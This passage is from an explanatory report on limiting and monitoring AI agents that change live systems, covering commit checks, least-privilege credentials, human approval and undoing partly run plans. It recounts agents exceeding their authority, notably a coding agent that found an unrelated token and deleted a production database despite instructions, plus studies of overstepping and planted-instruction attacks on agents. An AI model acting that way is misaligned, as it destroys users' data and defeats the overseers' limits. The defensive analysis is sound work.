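Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the verifier tax. Tests with stronger models suggest the opposite effect. In experiments by Kamath and colleagues on the same benchmark, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed slightly more tasks with Agent-C than without it. Soteria's monitor also raised the success rate on airline tasks.

Reddy and colleagues offer an explanation. They placed four small checks in front of the tools in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Its airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids, and the benchmark then grades the final database. A forbidden change therefore usually makes the task fail, while blocking it gives the agent another chance. With GPT-5.2, success on 50 airline tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. With the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with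 new runs gave nearly the same improvement. They did not repeat the GPT-5.2 test, and the 95% confidence interval for its improvement runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's improvement came from one check, which tested whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation. Only 5% of another check's blocks were correct. In retail, where the tools themselves reject forbidden requests, the checks made little difference.

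Small models don't always complete far fewer tasks when monitored, either. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench. On average, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a monitor, 68.9% when LeanGuard only refused calls, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. Even the smallest model completed 45% of tasks with hints. The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without a monitor and none with LeanGuard.

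Agents can complete far fewer ordinary tasks when those tasks require actions that the rules forbid. In a test with simulated attacks, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The monitor in *NOMOS* (2026) improved success on airline tasks, but on another benchmark it lowered success by up to 76 percentage points where legitimate work could look exactly like an attack.

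The verifier tax therefore doesn't hold in general. On customer-service tasks, capable agents with precise rules lose little from blocking and may gain. How much they lose depends mainly on how much legitimate work the rules also block.

### When the facts change after the check

Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data while it works. Live systems rarely meet this condition. Suppose the company has added a precondition to *promote B*: B must have all of A's data. At 10:00 this is true, and a checker approves the runbook. At 10:04 a network fault slows the copying, and B falls two minutes behind. At 10:06 the agent promotes B, relying on the approval from 10:00. B now accepts new writes but is missing two minutes of A's writes. Some of the missing writes may be in the snapshot, but engineers would have to merge them with B's new ones. GitHub faced this kind of problem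 in 2018.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The gap between check and use is especially long for agents. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that an agent using a web browser needs seconds or longer to process what it has observed and choose an action, and the page can change in the meantime.

Agents also tend to overlook signs that an assumption is wrong. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The researchers recommend rechecking assumptions against the actual environment.

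A monitor can do this by reading B's delay just before the promotion. This shortens the gap from minutes to milliseconds but doesn't close it, because A could receive another write in between. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes combining a check and the action that depends on it into a single tool, so that the model no longer runs between them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this and two other measures together reduced the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks.

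To close the gap completely, the system has to make the check part of the change, or keep the facts from changing until the action is finished. For the promotion, engineers can stop new writes to A, wait until B has caught up, and then promote B. B can't fall behind again because A is receiving no new writes.

### A stale check at AWS

Fixed logic can fail in the same way. On October 19, 2025, a stale check took down DynamoDB in one of AWS's main regions. Many other AWS services depend on this database service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the cause in detail.

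Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers (machines that distribute incoming requests) for each of the service's names. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the latest plan. Before applying a plan, each copy checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force.

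1. One Enactor made this check, passed it and began updating the names, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them to all the names.
3. The delayed Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The faster Enactor had started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan that was now in use.

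The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state that no Enactor could repair. It also removed every network address for the main name, so programs could not make new connections to DynamoDB through that name. Engineers restored the DNS information by hand after about two and a half hours, but the effects on other services lasted until the following afternoon. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

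Each Enactor wrote its changes in a transaction, so the system made either all of them or none. This kept each update consistent but didn't check whether the plan was still the newest. A commit check inside the transaction ("replace the current plan only if this one is newer") would have stopped the old plan from taking effect. The deletion also needed a check that no name used the plan, which is nearly the same rule as "no one deletes a server that carries traffic".

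### Deciding which changes should stop an action

A commit check that blocks an action whenever anything has changed would also block many safe actions, because most changes on a busy system are harmless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures this trade-off with a test system called ShiftGuard. It covers sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file, moving data to an archive and granting someone a role. For each one, another process makes a change after the agent reads the data and before the agent's action takes effect. The researchers paired changes that make the action unsafe with similar changes that don't.

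They compared three commit checks:

- A global check blocks the action if anything in the system has changed.
- A version check blocks it if the record that the agent read has a new version number.
- A condition check tests the facts that make the action safe.

One operation puts a data snapshot into use. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed validation and that its record is at version 17. The checks then respond to three possible changes as follows:

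| Change before the action | Global check | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| validation now failed; version 18 | block | block | block |
| audit field updated; version 18 | block | block | allow |
| note added elsewhere; still version 17 | block | allow | allow |

In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a condition check can be part of the command that makes the change. In simplified form:

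```
UPDATE snapshots
SET    promoted = true
WHERE  id = 'may-orders'
  AND  validation = 'passed'
  AND  promoted = false
  AND  policy = 'allowed'
  AND  integrity = 'ok';
```

If another process has changed the validation to "failed", no record matches, so the database changes nothing. A version check would replace the last four conditions with `version = 17`.

Zheng and colleagues first timed every change to fall between the check and the action. They tested each method on 3,520 cases, 1,600 of which had a harmless change. The table gives harmless changes blocked as a percentage of those 1,600 cases, and the other figures as percentages of all 3,520.

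| Method | Unsafe actions | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5 | 0 | 54.5 |
| Separate check, then action | 45.5 | 0 | 54.5 |
| Global check | 0 | 100 | 29.0 |
| Version check | 0 | 80 | 38.1 |
| Condition check | 0 | 0 | 74.4 |

The separate check did no better than no check because every change was artificially timed to come just after it. When other processes made changes at random moments, at most 0.2% of actions were unsafe with a separate check just before the action, compared with up to 66% without one. An ordinary monitor that checks just before each action therefore removes most of this risk, and the remaining risk matters most for actions that can't be undone.

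The 80% figure also depends on the test's design, because 80% of the harmless changes affected the record the agent had read. With random timing and 16 other processes running, the version check needlessly blocked 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were.

### Hazards that a condition check misses

A condition check covers only the conditions that someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't mention:

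- Another job starts using a file that the agent is about to delete.
- The approval for a new role expires.
- Someone puts a newer snapshot into use.
- Another process starts replacing the same password or key.
- The quota for extra workers runs out.

The condition check missed all five. The global and version checks stopped three of them, because those three changed the record that the agent had read. A cruder check can therefore protect against dangers nobody thought of, but it also blocks many actions needlessly. All the checks missed the other two, the new use of the file and the exhausted quota, which the database stores in other tables.

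Adding the missing condition isn't always enough. The researchers extended the deletion command to also check for other uses of the file. This worked if the other job had finished registering its use before the command started. If the registration and the command overlapped, the command used a view of the data taken before the registration was complete, and it deleted the file in all 100 trials. The deletion became safe only when both processes had to lock the file's record before going ahead, which added about 0.2 milliseconds. Similarly, a check that B has all of A's data is safe only if writes to A have to wait during the promotion.

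Checking permission in a separate system leaves a similar gap. When one service confirmed the agent's permission and the database then made the change, 9.1% of the actions were unsafe because someone withdrew the permission between the two steps.

### Version numbers supplied by the model

A version check also needs a reliable record of which version the agent read. Many tools accept the version number as part of the request, so a model could supply it. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small models and ran each one under every method. Unsafe actions occurred in 4.9% of cases when the version check used the model's number, and in none when it used the number that the surrounding software had recorded at the time of reading.

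The unsafe actions came from models that miscopied the version number. Suppose a model reads version 17 but writes 18 in its request. Another process then marks the validation as failed, which moves the record to version 18. The numbers now match, so the check passes and the agent puts a bad snapshot into use. Phi-4-mini wrote a wrong number in 44% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its cases ended in an unsafe action. The Qwen and Gemma models usually copied the number correctly, and their rate of unsafe actions was at most 1.1%. Larger models would probably make fewer copying mistakes, but having the software record the number would avoid them entirely.

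The models' reported confidence did not help to spot stale data. It was very high for 87% of their proposals and hardly related to whether the action was still safe.

The message agents received after an action was blocked affected what they did next. In 1,839 cases where the action had become unsafe, Zheng and colleagues varied the message and counted how often the agent retried the same action. This test also used small models.

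| Message to the agent | Tried again |
|---|---|
| the version changed, with possibly outdated data | 48.2% |
| the version changed, with current data | 26.6% |
| a precondition failed, with current data | 5.2% |
| which precondition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

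## Limits on what a plan is allowed to do

A condition check stops only the dangers that someone has listed, and the other checks also work only if they detect that a plan is bad. A limit on the agent's access doesn't depend on detecting a bad plan. If the agent's credentials (the passwords or tokens that show a system what a program may do) don't allow it to delete servers, no plan can delete one, however convincing the plan looks. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its work requires.

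### Five limits on the database agent

| Limit | For the failing database | Harmful plans that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Typed actions | the agent has *snapshot*, *promote*, *redirect* and *delete*, each for one named server, and no command line | deleting A before redirecting traffic |
| Separate read and write access | the agent investigates through an account that cannot change anything | any bad sequence of changes once it gets write access |
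| Credentials restricted by task and time | for one hour, the agent may snapshot A, promote B and redirect traffic to B | promoting B while it lacks some of A's writes |
| Cap on changes | the agent may delete at most one server per hour | deleting A, if A comes first |
| Deletion protection | the database service refuses to delete A until a person switches the protection off | any harm that doesn't involve deleting a server |

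Typed actions prevent many accidents by accepting only arguments of a stated kind. A script could delete every server whose name starts with "old", but a typed *delete* action accepts only a single name from a list.

Read-only access suits most of an investigation, but it still has risks. Logs can contain customer data, and a heavy query can slow down a server that is already failing.

An expiry time prevents an agent from using a permission left over from an earlier task. But if the current task includes removing A, the credential has to allow the deletion at some point. The company could issue that permission separately, after B has handled a full day of traffic.

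Caps on the number of changes work best against mistakes that repeat. If an agent starts deleting healthy servers and someone notices after two and a half hours, a cap of one deletion per hour limits the loss to three servers. But a cap treats all changes as equal, and one of those three may be the only server that matters. A cap can also delay the response to an emergency, such as when an agent needs to move 50 servers out of an overheating data centre.

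Deletion protection helps only if the agent can't switch it off, and an account that can edit a server's settings can often switch it off. An agent can also destroy data without deleting the server, for example by emptying its tables.

Even with all five limits, the agent could promote B too early or send all the traffic to a server that can't handle it. In GitHub's 2018 outage, promoting replicas caused the damage.

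### An environment deleted at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a service that AWS customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours in a region of mainland China. The Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

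According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people using them and gave the tools the same permissions as those people. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. Employees described another incident, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a published reply, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon also said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual change, and called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation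 by default.

The two accounts differ more on blame than on events. Amazon doesn't deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment, and both accounts describe permissions that were too broad. Amazon's analysis of the outage is internal, so outsiders can't tell why Kiro deleted the environment. But a role without permission to delete the live environment would have stopped the plan, whether it came from Kiro or from an engineer. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which might also have prevented the deletion, but only if the reviewer had noticed the problem.

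Some later outages led to a similar dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI later disappeared. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. It said its systems had allowed a user error to "have broader impact than it should have", which again describes a missing limit.

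### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

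1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion request, which removed the production database.

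The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion erased them too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the next day helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data.

The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked it to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation of its earlier actions is weak evidence of why it took them, but the deletion request shows that the instructions didn't stop the agent.

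PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nothing warned the company that the token could also delete volumes. He also says Railway offered no way to restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single environment in one project, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make it obvious which token to choose.

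Restricting the token to one environment might not have stopped this plan. PocketOS probably needed to manage domains for its live services, and a token for the live environment could still have deleted the live database. A credential that could only change domains would have reliably stopped the plan.

Delayed deletion would also have contained the damage. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. Railway changed the API after the incident. A cap would have made no difference, because the agent deleted only one volume. Restricting the agent to a list of typed actions would have helped only if it also had no command line, because the agent sent its request straight to Railway.

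### How often agents exceed their authority

Both incidents involved agents that could do more than anyone intended. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overstep when nothing stops them, using 286 test tasks developed from 44 real cases. In one example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some of them itself.

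For each task, the researchers specified the user's instruction, what would count as finishing it, and one or more actions outside the agent's authority. They deliberately left those actions technically possible. They ran four models from 2026 at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. Runs that completed the task included an unauthorised action about as often, at 19.1%. More reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate.

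In pairs of otherwise similar tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% of runs where someone had planted malicious instructions. Defences that look only for attackers would therefore miss many of these failures.

The researchers built the tasks around known cases of overstepping, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday work. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so agents may have taken others. A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts matched a human annotator's on 97 of the 100 runs the annotator checked.

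*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested agents in company software. In more than 99% of runs, the agents looked something up before acting. Yet in 32.8% of the runs where the action was not authorised, they did harm before finding enough evidence to know whether it was allowed. The figure was 7.2% for GPT-6 Astra, which usually read the policy first. When the four strongest setups gathered enough evidence first, they made the right decision in at least 97% of unauthorised cases. A company could enforce this order in software by withholding write access until the agent has retrieved the relevant policy.

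### Permissions that cannot grow unnoticed

Writing a separate set of permissions for every task by hand would take too long. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write them and a conventional program enforce them. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, depending on the arguments. For the failing database, the rules might look like this in simplified notation:

```
allow snapshot  when server = "A"
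allow promote   when server = "B"
allow redirect  when server = "B"
```

A call runs only if at least one rule allows it and no rule forbids it, as in the policy language Cedar. No rule here allows the agent to delete A, so it can't, even though no rule forbids it.

The model writes the initial rules from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have altered. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. A solver then looks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If there is none, the change only narrows the permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change expands them and needs approval.

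In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The model proposes access to three more tools, which needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts messages to that name. Progent applies this change automatically.
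4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to do so, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

If the planted email had also fooled the model that writes the rules, that model might have proposed allowing email to be sent. The solver would have classified this as an expansion of permissions, and an approver could have refused it.

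Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, in which attackers plant instructions in data that an agent reads. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9 | 1.0 |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3 | 3.9 |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests, the system automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to simulate a careless user. The results therefore reflect the quality of the model-written rules, not the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval. When the first set of rules stayed fixed throughout a task, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion. Only 6%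 of the proposed changes were expansions.

Current models may need less protection against this kind of attack. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against two undefended 2026 models in a small test on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The models still attempted some calls that served the attacker, and the paper's permission system blocked them.

Permissions must allow the functions a task requires, so an attack can still use them. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes agents running on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that lets each program reach only the functions it has been given. AgentDojo attacks succeeded 48% of the time when agents had every function. With only the functions needed for the task, 7% still succeeded, even though the kernel refused all 2,095 attempts to call others. *NOMOS* reports that, in similar tests with stricter rules, planted instructions diverted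 payments to recipients already on the approved list.

The same gap exists for the database. If Progent's rules allow *delete* for A, they also allow it before traffic is redirected to B, because a rule checks only the tool and its arguments. The model could wait until after the redirect to propose this permission. Because the proposal would expand what the rules allow, a person could see it when the deletion makes sense.

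### Separating diagnosis from repair

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides access between several agents that handle faults in cloud systems. The Observer plans the investigation but can't run commands. It sends a Probe, which can only read, or an Executor, which can make changes. A filter blocks any Executor command that isn't on an approved list.

For the failing database, the Observer could have the Probe measure how far B is behind A, and call the Executor only when B has caught up. A mistaken investigation would change nothing. But if *delete* is on the approved list, the filter would still let the Executor delete A at the wrong moment.

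Yang and colleagues tested AOI on 86 incidents in live test systems, where the task was to detect, locate, explain or repair a fault. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, AOI solved 58.1% of them, compared with 43.0% for an earlier multi-agent system, STRATUS, and 14.7% for a basic agent. With another small model, Qwen3-14B, AOI solved 66.3% in at least one of five attempts and STRATUS solved 41.9%. On average, a single attempt solved 38.6% with AOI and 22.1% with STRATUS.

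The researchers credit the separation for much of the improvement, because the agent can explore freely without damaging anything. But AOI also manages memory differently from the other systems, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separation. The results show that a system with restricted access can solve more incidents, but they don't measure how many harmful changes the restrictions prevented.

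### Interlocks and trusted controllers

Industrial engineers have long used limits that work regardless of what the control program does. One such limit is the interlock, a device or separate piece of logic that prevents an action unless some condition is met. For example, a switch on a machine's guard door can cut power to the motor whenever the door is open, even if the controller sends a start command.

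Suppose an AI system controls the inlet valve of a 1,000-litre tank. Up to 20 litres can flow in per second, and the valve takes five seconds to close, so up to 100 litres can enter while it closes. If a float switch that works independently of the AI system starts closing the valve at 900 litres, the tank can't overflow.

Simplex applies this reasoning to whole controllers. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed the design in the 1990s. A controller that performs well but is too complex to verify normally runs the system, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A small trusted program selects which one controls the system.

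This program relies on a set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. It leaves the complex controller in control only if every state the system could reach before the next check is recoverable. For the tank, the simple controller closes the valve, so any level up to 900 litres is recoverable. If the program checks the level once per second, up to 20 litres can enter between checks, so it must switch controllers as soon as it measures more than 880 litres.

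This argument does not depend on how the complex controller behaves, so it still holds if engineers replace that controller with a language model. It does depend on the level sensor working and the valve not jamming. Plants often give safety systems their own sensors for this reason.

Simplex is harder to apply to the database. One could define a state as recoverable if some server or snapshot holds all the customer data, and block any action that would lead to an unrecoverable state. That would prevent the agent from deleting the only complete copy. But the simple controller also needs a safe action to take, and stopping isn't always safe. If the agent stops after promoting B but before redirecting the traffic, users keep writing to A while B no longer receives those writes. The simple controller would need a tested procedure for reaching a safe state from every intermediate one.

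*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they are unreliable and can invent information. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this guidance for industrial sites with eight partner agencies, including the national cybersecurity centres of Britain, Canada and Australia.

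The agencies recommend several limits:

- Plants should send data out to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access to the control network.
- A person should be involved when AI actively controls equipment, since problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- Operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

The last recommendation resembles Simplex, but each operator has to work out thresholds that leave enough time to switch. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need after a switch. The guidance is voluntary and contains no measurements of how well these limits work.

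### Human approval

Approval limits an agent only if the agent can't act without it. The PocketOS agent had instructions to ask first, but its token worked without approval. Kiro requests approval by default, but users can configure which actions it may take.

Agents also don't reliably ask the user before acting. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, they consulted the user before finishing the task in only 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of these runs and in 21.6% of the others. The difference doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because an agent that asks may be more careful in other ways. The simulated user refused any unauthorised action that an agent proposed, so the agents that consulted the user and still overstepped either never mentioned the action or took it despite the refusal.

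A reviewer's decision depends heavily on what the request shows. The PocketOS deletion identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Someone who was asked to approve it, and who knew that the agent was working in staging, might well have agreed. Compare these two requests for the failing database:

> Run delete(server="db-7f3a")?

> Permanently delete server A? It carries all user traffic, and no snapshot exists.

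The second request takes more work to produce because software has to look up the facts rather than rely on the agent's own description, which may contain the same mistake as the plan. Plain summaries similarly helped people review access policies in a user study by Vatsa and colleagues.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment that uses plain descriptions of this kind, each including the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which go beyond what the user wanted. Bad requests would probably be much rarer in real operations, which makes them harder to catch.

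Suppose a team receives 200 approval requests a day, two of which are harmful. A reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 99% of the time and gets little feedback that anything is wrong. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes. If automatic limits decided 188 of the requests and left 12 for the reviewer, including both harmful ones, reading those would take six minutes, and one in six should be refused.

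Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are poor at watching for rare events. In experiments prompted by the work of wartime radar operators, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. The volunteers missed more jumps after the first half hour. Approving an agent's requests is a different task, but it also involves long stretches in which nothing is wrong. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

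Too many approval requests can weaken this limit. For the database, the agent could take snapshots and read logs without asking, while a person approves the promotion and the deletion separately. Each approval should cover one action on one server and expire after a few minutes. A reviewer asked to approve the whole repair before the agent has looked at anything can't judge the plan, because it doesn't exist yet.

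## Undoing a plan that has partly run

A plan that passed every check can still stop halfway, because a service times out, a permission expires or a commit check blocks the next change. Take the runbook for the failing database in its production form, which stops new writes first:

1. stop writes to A
2. snapshot A
3. promote B
4. redirect traffic to B
5. delete A

The first step does harm unless the later steps follow. If the promotion fails, A refuses writes and B can't accept them, so nobody can place an order. Before the plan started, A was failing but still accepted orders. If the plan had finished, customers would have had a healthy server.

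The agent may not know how far the plan got. If the promotion times out, B may still be a replica, or it may have become a main server and only the confirmation was lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) interrupted agents' tool calls before a change took effect, halfway through it, or after it but before the confirmation arrived. It tested two 2026 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on four tasks, including a database migration and a cloud deployment. The table shows how often they recovered, as a percentage of the trials in which they could complete the same task without an interruption.

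| Response to the error | Fault before the change | Halfway through | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77 | 0 | 43 |
| Try again, with a key that marks repeated requests | 77 | 0 | 46 |
| Check what happened, then decide | 77 | 26 | 75 |

Blind retries never repaired a half-finished change. Checking before acting worked in the cloud task, where the new version was already running and the agent only had to switch traffic to it, but failed in the other three tasks. In one, an interrupted command left a lock file that blocked later commands, and the recovery method had no step for removing it.

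Retrying after a lost confirmation can also charge a customer twice. Across 12 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash duplicated a change in 66% of trials when it simply retried. Marking repeated requests helped only where the service checked the mark. When the researchers made every service check it, the two models' recovery rate rose from 33% to 97% and the duplicates disappeared.

### Transactions, snapshots and compensating actions

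A database transaction groups changes so that the database applies all of them or none. If a bank's database crashes after taking $100 from one account and before adding it to another, it discards the first change when it restarts. This is the cleanest form of undo, but it normally covers only changes inside one database. The runbook's steps are sent to a database service, a storage service and whatever directs the traffic, which don't share a transaction.

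Restoring a snapshot returns a system to its saved state regardless of which steps ran or in what order, but it also erases every good change made since. If engineers restore a 10:00 snapshot at 10:30, they lose half an hour of orders. Restoring the agent's own saved state has a different danger, because the outside world stays as it is. Wang and colleagues note that a restored agent can repeat a payment it has already made. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a related flaw, in which restoring an agent brings back a permission that was supposed to expire.

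A compensating action is a step that reverses an earlier one, as a refund reverses a charge. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described sagas, long sequences in which every step has a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. This preserves changes that other people made in the meantime. But someone has to write each compensating action, it can fail too, and it rarely restores the old state exactly. For example, a customer who gets a refund may still have paid an overdraft fee because of the original charge.

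### The database plan in reverse

Suppose that B had caught up with A before the promotion. The table goes through the runbook backwards.

| Step | How to reverse it | Customers' writes |
|---|---|---|
| 5. delete A | impossible, but engineers can build a new server from the snapshot | the new server lacks everything written since the snapshot |
| 4. redirect traffic to B | stop writes to B, copy the new ones to A, then send traffic back to A | without the copying, the new writes are only on B |
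| 3. promote B | rebuild B as a replica of A | this erases any writes that are only on B |
| 2. snapshot A | no need | unaffected |
| 1. stop writes to A | allow writes again | attempts that failed in the meantime are lost unless customers try again |

If the promotion fails, allowing writes to A again is enough. Once customers are redirected to B, the plan gets harder to undo every minute because new orders exist only on B. If customers place 50 orders a minute and engineers take ten minutes to notice that B is too slow, A will be missing 500 orders. An agent that simply reversed each step would send customers back to A without restoring those orders, then erase the only copies by rebuilding B. To undo the plan correctly, the agent must copy the orders from B to A, a step with no counterpart in the original plan. A fixed reversibility score for each type of action, such as GuardedAct's,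 can't reflect that the same redirect is easy to reverse after a second but hard to reverse after an hour.

A checker can identify some irreversible actions before anything runs. *POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions leads back to the state before it. None of the agent's four tools can make "A exists" or "B is a replica" true again, so a checker can tell from the action descriptions that the agent couldn't reverse the deletion of A or the promotion of B. *POLAR* describes a system that derives the recovery steps in advance and shows them to the person who approves the action.

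### Keeping a repair only if things got no worse

A repair can also finish and still do harm. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that tries repairs for cloud failures and undoes those that make matters worse. Two of its four agents detect and diagnose failures and have read-only access. A third carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes them.

STRATUS judges a repair by a severity score for the state *s* of the whole system:

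μ(*s*) = *w*<sub>1</sub> × alerts + *w*<sub>2</sub> × broken service agreements + *w*<sub>3</sub> × unhealthy nodes

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. The repair agent records the current state, runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

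This leads to a guarantee called transactional no-regression. Let *s*<sub>0</sub> be the state in which STRATUS detected the failure. Then every state *s* that the agents see between repairs satisfies:

μ(*s*) ≤ μ(*s*<sub>0</sub>)

Whenever no repair is in progress, the system is no worse than when STRATUS found the failure. The proof is that reading changes nothing, STRATUS keeps a repair only if it has not raised the severity, and undoing a repair returns the system to its state before the repair.

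The proof rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- The undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- Each repair has a limited number of commands.

It also assumes that nothing else makes the system worse. If the original fault spreads while the agents are reading logs, severity can rise above its starting level without any mistake by STRATUS.

The guarantee doesn't apply while a repair is running. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, and STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, a bad software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30 before STRATUS returns the system to 15. Customers still experience the rise to 30, although the other agents never see it.

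Whether STRATUS keeps a repair also depends on the weights. Suppose a failure causes four alerts, two broken service agreements and one unhealthy node, and a repair clears two alerts but takes down a second node. With all weights at 1, severity falls from 7 to 6 and STRATUS keeps the repair. If nodes have a weight of 3, severity rises from 9 to 10 and STRATUS undoes it. The score doesn't include lost data, so a repair that lost customers' orders without setting off an alert would count as harmless.

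### How the undo agent works

STRATUS manages applications through Kubernetes, a platform that takes a description of the desired state and adjusts the running system to match. For each change, STRATUS saves the command and the affected resource's earlier state on a stack. To undo changes, the undo agent mechanically works through the stack from the top, starting with the latest change, and has Kubernetes restore each earlier state.

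STRATUS rejects commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This works well for configuration, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the earlier state may not be enough for an application's own data and its interactions with outside services.

STRATUS also checks that the original alert has cleared, that users' requests succeed and that all components are healthy before it declares success. In one test, a service was running the wrong program. Every component looked healthy, but 115 of 117 trial requests failed. STRATUS kept investigating and replaced the program, after which none of 120 requests failed.

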